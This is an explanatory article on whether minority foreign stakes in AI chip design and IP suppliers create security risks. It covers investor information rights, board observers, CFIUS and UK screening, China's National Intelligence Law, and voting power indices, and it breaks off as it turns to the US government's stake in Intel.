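# Do non-controlling foreign stakes in semiconductor suppliers create AI security risks?

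## What is a non-controlling stake, and why might one in a chip supplier matter for AI?

A non-controlling stake, or minority stake, is a shareholding that does not let its owner decide a company's important matters. Pension funds, private investors, rival firms, venture capital funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, all hold them. Most of these stakes concern only their holders. Governments look more closely when the company designs chips for artificial intelligence (AI), or licenses designs that go into those chips, and when the investor answers to a foreign state. Reviewing foreign investments on national security grounds is called investment screening, and governments disagree about how small a stake can be and still warrant it.

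### Shares, votes, boards and funds

A company's ownership is divided into shares. An ordinary share carries a claim on profits and, usually, one vote. Shareholders vote mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves large decisions, while managers run the company from day to day. Anyone with more than half the votes can normally choose the board and so control the company, but under US foreign-investment screening law an investor can have control with far fewer votes. Non-voting shares carry only the claim on profits, though their terms may let the holder convert them into voting shares later.

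Suppose an investor buys 5% of a large listed company on the stock exchange. It buys the shares from whoever is selling and signs no agreement with the company. It gets 5% of the dividends and votes but no private information, only the published accounts that anyone can read. In the United States, an investor that goes above 5% of a class of voting shares must also identify itself in a public report within five days of the purchase, according to *Schedules 13D and 13G*, a guide from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Investors who want to influence control of the company file a long form, and passive investors can use a shorter one, as the law firm Husch Blackwell explains in *SEC Adopts Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*.

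An investor buying 5% of a start-up negotiates terms with the company itself, and the contracts can matter more than the shares. Most US venture deals start from model documents published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body. Under NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), any investor above an agreed number of shares receives annual accounts, quarterly accounts within 45 days and the yearly budget. It may also visit the premises, examine the books, question the company's officers and buy enough of each new share issue to keep its percentage. An optional clause lets a named investor send a board observer, who attends board meetings and receives the directors' papers but cannot vote. NVCA's *Voting Agreement* can add the right to choose certain directors, and the company's charter lists the major actions that need investors' approval, as the law firm Gesmer Updegrove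 notes.

These rights have limits. The company may refuse to show trade secrets to a visiting investor, and it may send an observer out of the room when directors discuss them. The information and observer rights lapse when the company lists its shares, so an investor can lose much of its access even if it keeps its 5% stake.

A listed company can also sell a block of shares directly to one investor on terms they negotiate. The US government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. According to Intel, the government accepted no board seat and no governance or information rights, and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Despite the size of its stake, it has less access than a start-up investor with a board observer seat. In December 2025, Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, invested $2 billion in Synopsys, which makes chip design software, and ABI Research reports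 that the two companies expanded their joint engineering work at the same time. Such deals are common in the sector. Nvidia spent more than $70 billion on corporate deals in one fiscal year, much of it on shares in its own partners and customers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026).

Many stakes reach a company through a fund. A general partner manages the fund and picks the companies, and limited partners supply the money. The company deals with the fund as its shareholder and may know little about who is behind it. Willkie's *Expanded CFIUS Jurisdiction* (2020), a law firm's guide, describes limited partners without significant rights in the company as "silent" partners, whose funds may fall outside the wider US review. A silent partner may still learn about the company from the general partner. The NVCA model contract allows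 an investor to pass confidential information to its own partners in the ordinary course of business if it tells them to keep it confidential.

### How companies make an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200, is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Several industries contribute to making each one.

Engineers seldom design a chip from scratch. They license reusable parts, such as processor cores, from chip intellectual property (IP) firms. The best known is the British company Arm, which charges for the licence and then collects a royalty on the chips its customers sell. In its 2026 fiscal year, Arm earned $2.31 billion from licences and $2.61 billion from royalties. Its technology matters to AI mostly through the general-purpose processors, or CPUs, that feed data to accelerators and coordinate the work. Nvidia's Vera processor has 88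 Arm-based cores. Arm (2026) told its shareholders that Google's Axion, Amazon's Graviton and Microsoft's Cobalt processors are also Arm-based, and Arm expects its share at the largest cloud companies to approach half.

Engineers then need electronic design automation, software that turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout a factory can print and catches errors before manufacturing. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market. Even in China, where the government would much prefer a domestic supplier, they hold more than 70% of the market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). American companies account for 68% of the combined world market for design software and IP, and for 51% of chip design, according to industry briefing figures in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing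 bottlenecks* (2025).

Chip design firms come next, combining licensed blocks with their own circuits and sending the finished design to another company's factory. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the accelerators that matter for advanced AI.

To make an AI chip, a factory first prints the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. A memory maker supplies high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the die busy. A packaging plant then mounts the die and memory on one base, usually using a process called CoWoS. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, and that it prints a die roughly 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and packages it roughly eight weeks before. Epoch AI also estimates that the four big designers bought over 90% of the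 world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic output. Packaging and memory therefore limited the supply of AI chips that year more than die printing did.

Small holdings in design and IP firms get so much attention for two reasons, even though the tightest bottlenecks are in factories. First, a design firm's value lies in its files and its engineers' knowledge, and someone who sees a file can copy it, whereas a factory is hard to move. Second, many companies license the same designs. A mistake in one start-up's accelerator hurts that start-up's customers, but a mistake in a widely licensed core ends up in the products of every company that licensed it, including competitors that do not know who owns shares in their supplier.

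### Four ways a stake could do harm

The most familiar worry is that a foreign state might learn how a leading design moves data between memory and arithmetic units, or how engineers test it, and use that knowledge to speed up its own AI chips. The harm is limited because a good design still needs an advanced factory, and one company runs most of those. But the know-how can also save years of failed attempts on older manufacturing processes, and nobody can take it back once a foreign state has it.

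A state might also want to find flaws in the hardware that other countries use to run their AI, not to build the chip itself but to spy on that hardware or disable it. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* statement, which explains when ministers will examine a deal, gives a closely parallel example from another industry. In it, a buyer with ties to a hostile state gains access to the source code of air traffic control software and could search it for vulnerabilities.

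A state might also steer a supplier by pressing it to drop a product, delay a feature, favour one customer or open a research centre where it suits the state. To do this, the state would need influence over the company's decisions, which information alone does not provide.

A foreign investor might also gain the means to interrupt supply. The chip design software industry went through a cut-off in 2025, though a government caused it, not a shareholder. According to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), issued by Siemens's software chief on 3 July, the US Commerce Department sent Siemens a letter on 23 May restricting sales of design software to customers in China. The department later withdrew the restriction, and Siemens restored access. Jacobs, in *US lifts chip design software export ban to China*, puts the episode at under six weeks. It illustrates the harm well but is a poor precedent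 for how an investor could cause it, because the department used its legal power over exports, and an investor with 5% of the votes has no comparable power.

These four harms roughly fit the categories that US reviewers already use. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the Treasury-led body that reviews foreign investments, publishes a risk matrix with eight categories. Technology transfer covers know-how. Information security and cybersecurity cover the discovery of weaknesses. Supply assurance covers interruption and, because it includes changes in future supply, much of what steering could achieve. Product integrity, which concerns the deliberate lowering of a product's quality, belongs partly to steering and partly to weaknesses, since an investor able to shape a product might introduce a flaw as well as find one.

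### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

To judge whether a particular deal is dangerous, CFIUS breaks each risk into three parts. Threat is the foreign investor's intent and capability to impair national security. Vulnerability is how far the nature of the company's business leaves it open to such impairment. Consequence is the effect on national security that could reasonably follow if the investor exploited the vulnerability. The committee must assess all three, on credible evidence, before it suspends a deal, attaches conditions or refers the deal to the President, who can prohibit it.

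British ministers consider the target (what the company does), the acquirer (who is buying, and with what ties) and the degree of control the purchase brings. K2 Integrity, a risk consultancy, treats the British and American schemes as equivalent, which is roughly right, but they treat small stakes differently. The British scheme makes degree of control a separate factor, so a small stake is itself a reason to see less risk, and the UK government adds that a record of passive investing may also indicate less risk. The American definitions don't list size separately, and it matters only so far as it affects what the investor can do.

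An imaginary start-up licenses a memory controller to three makers of AI accelerators. A 5% stake in it could go to a foreign pension fund or to a fund that a rival state directs to build up its chip industry. Either way, the source code is equally sensitive and the same three customers depend on the start-up. The two buyers have very different intent, but they did before the purchase too. The purchase itself can change capability, meaning what the investor can see, ask for or block. It may also change vulnerability if the start-up comes to depend on the investor's money. The law, the documented cases and the statistics on minority investment help show which of the three elements a small holding changes, and by how much.

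### Two intuitions

Many people in business and finance think a shareholder without control can do little. The other shareholders can outvote someone who holds 5%. A board observer has no vote, the company can exclude the observer from discussions of trade secrets, and a confidentiality contract covers whatever else the observer learns. A determined state can also seek a chip design without appearing on a shareholder list, for example by hiring the engineers or breaking into the network. Chip start-ups spend heavily for years before they sell anything, so turning investors away can mean that some technology is never developed.

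Security officials tend to assume that a state wants access and can do without control. A government that hopes to copy a design needs a few good documents or frank conversations, not the power to choose the chief executive. A friendly investor has a natural reason to ask for both, and other shareholders can't prevent this by outvoting it because such requests don't come to a vote.

In the White House's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025), President Trump accuses China and other adversaries of directing investment into US companies, often through funds in third countries, to obtain technology, intellectual property and "leverage in strategic industries". He also promises to keep welcoming passive investments "from all foreign persons", with no exception for those adversaries. The two positions are consistent because the memorandum's definition of passive excludes voting,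 board and other governance rights, managerial influence and any non-public access to technology. Few people on either side would object to a holding that fits this definition.

The other non-controlling stakes are disputed. Some give the investor access without control, such as an observer seat on a start-up's board, and people disagree about how much an observer learns. Others are passive on paper, but it is unclear whether they stay passive in practice once the investor and the engineers know each other.

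## What can a minority shareholder learn about a chip company's technology?

An investor can learn a good deal about a chip company before buying a stake, and sometimes learns very little after buying one. How much it learns depends on the contracts it signs, how careful the company's managers are, and whether the two sides' engineers work together. The size of the stake matters mainly because larger investors can negotiate better terms.

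### How information reaches an investor

Before buying a stake in a company, an investor examines it in a process called due diligence. For a chip start-up, the technical part usually includes a presentation of the architecture, measurements from early chips, the product schedule and long conversations with the lead engineers. A confidentiality agreement normally covers all this. A careful company withholds its design files or shows them only to an independent expert, but a company running out of cash may be less careful.

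A prospective investor can learn about a company's technology during due diligence, before buying any shares. In *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (2024), the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) reports that some American and European firms allege that China-based investors offered them money, collected proprietary data during due diligence and then withdrew. One British firm agreed to a takeover and began handing over technology in exchange for part of the price, but the Chinese buyer walked away and the firm faced bankruptcy. NCSC names none of these companies, and the British deal was for the whole firm. Still, a prospective minority investor can ask the same questions, and a rule based on the size of a stake would not cover one who never bought shares.

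After buying a stake, a shareholder has some legal right to information. Many US start-ups incorporate in Delaware, where Section 220 of the corporate code lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect a company's books and records. In March 2025 the legislature narrowed "books and records" to a list of formal documents, such as board minutes and board papers, and left out informal email, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). A shareholder may get further records if the company lacks sufficient formal ones. Mondaq reports that a court may also order specific extra records if the shareholder shows a "compelling need" and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary and essential. Board papers can contain technical information, but NVCA's model contract has investors waive this right until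 the company lists its shares. A foreign state would find this a slow and conspicuous way to learn about a chip.

Contracts give more regular access, but the usual information rights mainly cover financial and shareholding data, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Some investors also obtain a catch-all right to request any reasonable information about the company's business or prospects, though Built In's *Founder Cheatsheet* notes that the company may still refuse to disclose trade secrets. For foreign investors, NVCA offers an optional clause that bars access to "material nonpublic technical information", the US legal term for non-public know-how needed to design, make or test critical technology. NVCA acknowledges in its notes that the term's boundaries may be unclear and suggests that limiting the foreign investor to financial information may be safer.

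Even financial figures can reveal a company's product plans. Under the NVCA model, the company breaks its yearly budget down by month. A reader who knows the industry can use the month of the large payment to the factory to estimate when the chip will launch.

Investors who come in through a fund may also learn about a company's technology through the fund's advisory board, where large limited partners sometimes sit. *Specific clarification for investment funds*, a US regulation in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, exempts such a seat from review only if, among other conditions, it gives the foreign partner no access to technical information of this kind. This condition suggests that regulators thought a seat could sometimes provide such access.

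A director sees far more than any of these investors. Directors of a Delaware company generally have unrestricted access to its information, as two corporate lawyers, Gasaway and Winter, explain in *The Board Observer* (2025). But directors also owe the company a duty of loyalty, which generally includes keeping its secrets. They are also supposed to recuse themselves, which means leaving the room while the other directors discuss a matter in which they have a conflict of interest.

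Cutting off an investor's access to information through a board seat takes some effort once the relationship sours. FemtoMetrix, a US maker of measuring instruments for the chip industry, gave the Korean company Avaco a board seat in a 2020 funding round, and Avaco filled it with one of its own employees in 2021. The two companies later fell out, and Avaco sued. In October 2024, FemtoMetrix and other shareholders changed the rules to bar from the board anyone employed by a company in commercial litigation against FemtoMetrix. They then removed Avaco's director, who had served for about three years. They said they wanted to keep sensitive information from Avaco during the lawsuits. A Delaware court upheld the change in August 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The court ruled on the wording of a contract and did not decide whether Avaco had misused any information.

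Board observers are common in start-ups. Gasaway and Winter cite a January 2024 survey in which 82% of venture funds reported using them. Contracts most often limit observers' access to legal advice, because sharing it with an outsider would normally destroy its legal protection. They often exclude trade secrets too, particularly when the investor might compete with the company.

Board observers owe the company no duty of loyalty, so only a contract obliges them to keep its information confidential. The National Venture Capital Association's model agreement once required observers to treat information in a "fiduciary manner", but the association dropped the phrase in 2020. An observer may instead owe a duty of loyalty to the investor, and the law firm Stradley Ronon notes that some investors prefer observer seats because they want to avoid conflicting obligations.

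How easily a company can exclude a board observer depends on the contract's wording. Law Insider's *Common use of Observer Rights Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from Astera Labs, which makes chips that connect the parts of AI servers. The clause lets the company exclude an observer whose presence "could" disclose trade secrets or confidential information. NVCA's current model requires that disclosure be "reasonably likely" and that the information be a trade secret or highly confidential, unless the company can point to competitive harm or a conflict of interest. Under either wording, someone at the company has to recognize sensitive material before the meeting to keep the observer from seeing it.

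An investor can learn the most about a chip company's technology through joint projects and staff exchanges. An investor that is also a customer or supplier may sign a development agreement when it buys shares. Nvidia and Synopsys, for example, expanded their joint engineering when Nvidia invested. Engineers on such a project need interface specifications, test results and sometimes source code. The trade-secret exceptions in the shareholder contract do little to limit this access, so the development agreement has to specify which files the investor's staff may open and what they may do with them.

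Visiting engineers also learn by talking. RAND, a US research organisation, similarly argues that insights from AI research are far harder to contain than a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because they are spread across code, documents, communications and human expertise. The two companies could run the same project without either buying shares in the other.

### Which information is worth most

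A state might want chip information to improve its own accelerators or to attack AI systems that run on someone else's. The ranking of this information from least to most valuable is a judgement, and it would change somewhat if the state had only one of those aims.

Financial results are the least useful information. They show whether the company is likely to survive and roughly what its chips cost to make, but nobody can design an accelerator from them. A customer list is slightly more useful. A state-backed rival can use it to decide which customers to offer lower prices, and an intelligence agency can see which cloud companies run the chip and where it could exploit a flaw. Product plans show which memory and arithmetic formats the company plans to use, so a rival can copy those choices or time its own launch around the company's. The plans lose value once the product is on sale.

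Test and yield data show which circuits fail, how engineers work around the failures and what share of the chips on a silicon wafer work (the yield). The workarounds would help a state whose factories use older processes, but much of the data applies only to one factory's process. Architecture documents are more widely useful. They explain how data moves through the chip, why the designers rejected the alternatives and how the security features work. This could save a competent rival months of failed experiments, and it would also show an attacker where to look for weaknesses.

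Design source code is the text that software turns into a chip's layout. A rival with the code could copy whole blocks of the design, and an attacker could search it for flaws. But the code is bulky and hard to use without the company's tests and tools, and a rival would still need an advanced factory to make the chips.

Knowing about an unpatched hardware flaw doesn't help a state improve its own accelerators, but it is the most useful kind of information for attacking other people's. Researchers at NC State (2025) found one such flaw, which they call GATEBLEED. It lets a program with no special permissions infer private data by observing an accelerator's circuits power up and down during AI work, and the attack is more effective on deeper neural networks. The researchers point out that engineers cannot simply patch a hardware flaw as they would a software one. Replacing the chips takes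 years, so early knowledge of a flaw stays useful for a long time.

An attacker would mainly want a model's weights. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that a thief who has them can run or adapt the model at negligible marginal cost. The chip matters because its memory has to hold the weights, ready for use, while the model runs. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), adversaries with physical access to a graphics processor can extract an entire model from the unencrypted traffic between it and the rest of the computer.

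Chip designers have responded with confidential computing, which encrypts data and isolates it inside the hardware. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined Nvidia's version and found it so proprietary and complex that they first had to reconstruct how it works. A leaked architecture document would spare an attacker that work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that current protections offer some security but were not designed to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries.

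Secrecy about chip designs also makes it harder for outsiders to protect the chips. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich judge today's AI hardware to be poorly defended against attacks that recover secrets by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Independent researchers struggle to study the problem because the designs are not public, so a state with inside documents would know more than most of the people trying to protect the chips.

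AI may further raise the value of leaked source code. Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a blog post from a chip IP firm, discusses whether AI will find flaws in hardware at scale, as it already does in software. Arteris notes that AI models have had little hardware code to learn from, since the OpenCores library holds fewer than 900 archived designs, compared with 395 million public software repositories on GitHub. A state with a company's full source code could run its own models on it directly. Arteris has a commercial interest in the topic, and how much such a search would find is uncertain.

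An attacker with this knowledge would still have to run a program on the right machine or reach it physically, and then remove files that IAPS describes as terabytes in size. The companies whose investors learn the most also seldom make the chips that run the most valuable models. *CloakLM* puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 92%, and Nvidia is a listed company whose small shareholders see only what it publishes. Accelerator start-ups tell their investors much more, but few leading models run on their chips. The exception is a small IP firm that licenses its blocks to the big designers, because its investors might hear about a flaw that ends up in those designers' chips.

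### One start-up, two contracts

Suppose an American AI accelerator start-up sells 8% of its shares to a fund financed by a foreign government. The contract follows the NVCA model, including the optional monthly accounts, and the board meets once a month. In one version of the deal the fund has only the ordinary information clause, and in the other it also has a board observer seat.

| What the fund sees each month | Information clause | Information clause and observer seat |
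|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Income statement, cash flow and balance sheet, within 30 days | The same, with the managers' explanation |
| Customers | Total revenue, without names | Names of the main customers, expected orders, complaints |
| Schedule | Whatever spending against the budget implies | Dates, delays and the reasons for them |
| Engineering | Nothing routine | Summary slides on performance, failed tests and planned fixes |
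| Security flaws | Nothing | A briefing on serious ones, unless the company excludes the observer |
| Design source code | Nothing | Nothing |

In both versions, the fund also receives a quarterly list of shareholdings and the annual budget, and may visit and question the managers. Board papers differ between companies, so the right-hand column shows what a typical set would contain if the company withheld little.

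After a year, the fund with the information clause has twelve sets of accounts and a fair idea of when the chip will launch. The fund with the observer has the same 8% stake and the same votes, but it has also heard twelve discussions of which technical choices failed and why. NVCA's drafting notes describe an observer seat as often inconsistent with passive investment by a foreigner, and they mention side letters in which the foreign investor gives the seat up.

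The model also lets a company refuse a visit from a competitor, and an optional phrase lets it keep a competitor's observer out of the boardroom. But the model's definition of a competitor exempts a financial investor that holds less than 20% of a competing firm and cannot appoint any of that firm's directors. If the fund in the example also owned 15% of an accelerator company at home, without a board seat, it would not count as a competitor. The start-up could still withhold trade secrets, and it could negotiate a stricter definition if it knew about the other holding.

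### From the investor to the state

A state that owns the investor may not need to compel disclosure, because funds routinely report to their owners. The NVCA contract permits such reporting but forbids using the information for anything except monitoring the investment. Passing it to a domestic chip designer would therefore be a breach, but the start-up would have trouble finding out.

Private investors are harder to assess, and most of the argument about them concerns China's National Intelligence Law. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require that help. Under Article 28, people who obstruct the agencies face up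 to fifteen days' detention, or criminal penalties in serious cases.

Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads these duties broadly. The law never defines "intelligence", and it ties intelligence work to an official concept of national security that includes economic and technological matters. It does not distinguish obstruction from failure to help, and it gives nobody an explicit right to refuse. On this reading, if an intelligence officer asked a Chinese fund for a start-up's board papers, the fund would have little ground to decline.

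Jeremy Daum of the website China Law Translate reads the law more narrowly. He doubts that Article 7 was meant to make people actively gather or share information. Article 11, the best guide to what the agencies should collect, concerns foreign-backed conduct that endangers China's security, and a start-up's chip design plainly falls outside that. Article 8 also requires intelligence work to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. Yet Daum accepts that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist, so the two readings differ less in practice than in principle.

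The law's reach abroad is even less certain. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from the Swedish National China Centre, argues that nothing in the text prevents it from covering the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies. She also thinks the law changed little for Chinese citizens, because the state could already make such demands. NCSC (2023) is more cautious than much of the public debate, writing only that Chinese security laws "may" compel Chinese nationals who work for US firms in China to assist. Rush Doshi (2024), a former White House adviser on China, told a Senate committee that the Party can compel cooperation and require people to keep it secret. That secrecy would conflict with the start-up's contract, because the NVCA model lets an investor disclose what a law requires only if it promptly notifies the company, which an investor secretly helping an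 intelligence agency could hardly do.

Chinese authorities can also put pressure on people outside China without relying on a statute. Carlsson observes that these people may have family or property in China, which gives the authorities leverage over them whatever their citizenship. NCSC reports that an American start-up's chief executive told Congress that some Chinese venture firms may pay employees of US start-ups to obtain technology and then finance competitors that use it. According to TrendForce's *TEL Fined $5M in TSMC Trade Secrets Case* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, the chip equipment maker Tokyo Electron parted ways with a senior figure in its China business after discovering his links to investment vehicles that back emerging Chinese rivals.

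The evidence for these routes is uneven. The law is public, and so are many states' holdings in investment funds. The complaints about due diligence are companies' own allegations. NCSC's examples involve withdrawn offers, a takeover and paid employees, but none involves a minority shareholder who passed board papers to a government. The idea that one would do so is inferred from motive and opportunity. The inference is reasonable because a successful transfer would leave few traces, but the lack of traces would also let officials suspect almost any investor.

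### What remains if source code never leaves the company

Design source code rarely reaches shareholders, so chip engineers may find much of this concern overblown, and they are largely right. The standard contracts let a company refuse to hand the code over, boards have no reason to read it, and a sensible company restricts it even among its own staff. An investor that wanted it would do better to recruit the engineers. Tokyo Electron's other problem, the trade-secrets case in TrendForce's report, involved TSMC engineers and TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process, not a shareholder.

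Shareholders can still learn the reasons behind a design, which are short enough to remember. IAPS contrasts these with model weights, which nobody can memorise or pass on in conversation. An observer who hears that a team abandoned a memory arrangement after eight months of work can report this in a sentence, and a rival that takes the advice saves much of that time.

A company that discovers a serious weakness in a chip already on sale will probably tell its board before it tells most customers, since the weakness threatens revenue. Until customers can protect themselves, a one-paragraph summary of the flaw could be more useful to an intelligence agency than the source code. The company can keep a board observer out of that discussion if its chair remembers to do so in time. A director is harder to exclude, and an investor's engineer on a joint project may already have found the flaw.

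## When does a small stake give influence over a company's decisions?

A board observer can learn something about design just by attending meetings. Influencing the company is harder, because the investor has to change what the directors or managers decide. Votes are one way to do this, but the influence of a small block depends on who owns the other shares. Contracts and money often work better, and an investor can have plenty of both with very few shares.

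### Measuring voting power

The usual starting point is the Shapley–Shubik power index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954. In their model, shareholders join the yes side of a vote one at a time, in random order. The pivotal shareholder is the one whose votes bring the total to the number needed to pass the proposal. A shareholder's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which that shareholder is pivotal, so the powers of all the shareholders add up to one.

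In a company whose three shareholders own 40%, 35% and 25% and decide by simple majority, no one has a majority alone, but any two have one together. If they join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always completes the majority. Each shareholder comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has one third of the power, and the 25% holder has as much as the 40% holder.

Geronimo (2017), in *De Facto Control*, gives a more lopsided example with holdings of 50%, 49% and 1%. The largest holder needs one ally for a majority, and either of the others will do, so the 1% holder has the same power as the 49% holder (one sixth each on this index). Geronimo is writing about Philippine law, which caps foreign ownership in certain industries. He argues that a foreigner with a stake far below the cap could have as much voting power as someone with 49 times the shares.

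A large listed company may have one big investor, with a share *w*, and thousands of small holders who own the remaining 1 − *w*. When the investor joins the yes side, the small holders already there could have any share of the votes from zero to 1 − *w*, with every amount equally likely. The investor is pivotal, meaning its votes create the majority, if that amount is short of one half by no more than *w*. When *w* is below one half, the amounts that meet this condition span a width of *w* within a range of 1 − *w*, so the investor's power is *w*/(1 − *w*). A 10% stake gives 11% of the power, 20% gives 25%, and 30% gives 43%.

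Shapiro and Shapley (1978) proved the general result behind this formula in *Values of Large Games, I*. In a companion paper, *Values of Large Games II*, Milnor and Shapley (1978) called the small holders an "ocean" to suggest that they have no cohesion.

The formula fails if there is another large holder. If a founder holds 51%, the investor has no power, whatever the size of its stake, because the founder can decide every vote alone. Even a founder with 45% needs only a few of the small holders to win, and will rarely need the investor.

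The table gives the index for an investor who votes every share at a company that decides by simple majority.

| Investor's share | All others tiny, every share votes | All others tiny, 60% of shares vote | One other holder with 45%, the rest tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | 1% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 2% |
| 30% | 43% | 100% | 4% |

Turnout matters nearly as much as the size of the other holdings, because small shareholders often don't vote. *The Origin of Corporate Control Power* (2021), a study of Chinese listed companies, concludes that the ten largest holders practically decide the outcome of shareholder meetings among themselves. In a start-up, the founders and a few funds usually own nearly all the shares, so the 40/35/25 company is often the better model, and either side may need the votes of a fund with a modest stake to win.

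### How far to trust the index

*An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) tested the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power, on 444 large British companies, using shareholdings from the mid-1980s. Leech compared the results with older case studies and financiers' working rules. Berle and Means, who studied American corporations around 1930, had found that a shareholder with about 20% could usually dominate a company whose other shares were widely dispersed. The London Stock Exchange treated 30% as the threshold for control. By these standards, the index understated the power of large shareholders. Among 19 companies whose largest shareholder held more than 40%, it gave that shareholder over 90% of the power in only three or four.

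Leech preferred the Banzhaf index to the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf index counts how many losing alliances a shareholder could turn into winning ones, giving every alliance the same weight. At Sun Life, an insurer, the largest shareholder had 22% and the next largest had 3.5%. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the largest shareholder 28% of the power, while the Banzhaf index gives at least 98%, which amounts to control. At Liberty, a retailer, two shareholders had between 22% and 23% each. The Banzhaf index gives the larger one only 20% to 23% of the power, while the Shapley–Shubik figure is about the same as at Sun Life.

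The choice of index usually matters less for holdings of 5% or 10%. In the 268 companies whose largest holder had under 15%, that holder's median power was about 9% on the Shapley–Shubik index and either 9% or 15% on the Banzhaf index, depending on how Leech treated shareholders too small to appear in his data. This treatment could matter far more at individual companies. At Berisford, the largest holder held 5.8%, and its power on the Banzhaf index was 8% under one treatment and 53% under the other. A small investor may therefore have much more voting power than the simple formula implies when the other shares are widely dispersed.

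Exact figures for voting power are unreliable. *The power of the largest player* (2018) applies four indices to the same set of votes, and the largest voter's power is 40%, 50%, 58% or 100%, depending on the index.

These indices also leave out shareholders' opinions and alliances. A sovereign wealth fund that other investors distrust will be pivotal less often than the indices suggest, and a fund whose partners usually follow its lead will be pivotal more often. The indices also cover only shareholder votes, and shareholders do not vote on which memory a chip supports or which customer gets the first batch. Directors and managers make those decisions, and shareholders' power over them comes from choosing the directors.

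Leech adds that many fund managers avoid voting and instead press company managers in private. This pressure works because both sides can guess how a vote would go. Voting records would therefore reveal little about an investor who steered a company this way.

### Blocking stakes

Some decisions need more than a simple majority. In Britain, a company can change its constitution only if at least 75% of the votes cast are in favour, so a shareholder with just over 25% of those votes can block the change. The stake needed is smaller when some shareholders don't vote. If holders of 60% of the shares vote, a shareholder with just over 15% of all shares can block the change.

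Higher voting thresholds give smaller holders a veto. Geronimo describes a company with holdings of 60%, 20% and 20% whose rules require 81% to pass a resolution. Each shareholder can block any resolution, so the 60% holder has no more voting power than either of the others.

The power index barely reflects the blocking power that a veto gives. If all the other shareholders are tiny, an investor with 26% of the votes has 35% of the power when a simple majority decides. If proposals need 75% and everyone votes, the index is 34%, even though the investor can now block every proposal alone. Leech uses the United States at the International Monetary Fund to make the opposite point, that a veto can be overrated. The United States had about 18% of the votes and important decisions needed 85%, so people often inferred that it ran the Fund. Leech argues that control also requires being able to pass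 one's own proposals, which a veto doesn't provide.

A state that wants to steer a chip company can use a veto mainly as a bargaining tool. A blocking shareholder cannot order the company to build a research centre, but it can hold up a merger that needs a supermajority, or a change to the rules for issuing new shares, until the managers agree to build one. This threat gives the shareholder considerable leverage over a company that is short of cash, but little over one that has no such decisions coming up.

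### Influence that needs no votes

Start-up investors usually write their vetoes into contracts, where the size of the stake matters much less. Suppose a start-up sells a new class of shares amounting to 12% of the company, and a foreign fund buys two thirds of that class, or 8% of the company. If the charter requires a majority of the new class to approve any sale of the company, the fund can block a sale on its own, even if a founder holds 51% and the fund's power on the index is zero.

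The NVCA model agreement also has an optional list of decisions that need approval from directors chosen by investors. The list includes hiring or dismissing senior executives, changing the main business, and selling or licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. A fund that appoints one of those directors gains a say in decisions much closer to the product than any that shareholders vote on.

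An investor can have influence that no document records if the company may need more money from it. Chip start-ups spend for years before their first large sale, so their managers are always thinking about the next funding round. If an existing investor declines to take part, potential new investors wonder what it knows about the company. Managers therefore have a reason to keep that investor happy even if it asks for nothing. How strong the reason is depends on the company's alternatives. A start-up can ignore a difficult shareholder if several funds are competing to invest, but not if it has only six weeks of cash left.

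Loans give influence in a similar way, but on stricter terms. A lender can forbid further borrowing or large asset sales, and it can take the company's patents as security, which lets it claim them if the company misses a payment. Options, some loans and some non-voting shares can be converted into voting shares. An investor holding these may have 4% of the votes today and the right to 15% next year. Managers will take those future votes into account, so a reviewer who counts only current votes would underestimate the investor's influence.

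An investor can also be the company's largest customer, as G42 of Abu Dhabi was at the American accelerator maker Cerebras. A customer that supplies most of a start-up's revenue can shape the product by saying what it will buy, even if it owns no shares. Owning shares mostly helps it choose when to use that influence, because a shareholder that sees the monthly accounts knows when the company most needs its orders. Commercial ties can also lead to full ownership. The chipmaker Nexperia was a customer and minority shareholder of Newport Wafer Fab in Wales before becoming its owner.

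An investor that uses any of these levers to bully a company reduces the value of its own shares. This restrains a pension fund, but a state with a strategic aim may accept the loss.

### The US government's stake in Intel

Two recent cases show stakes serving a state's ends, and in both the state is the United States.

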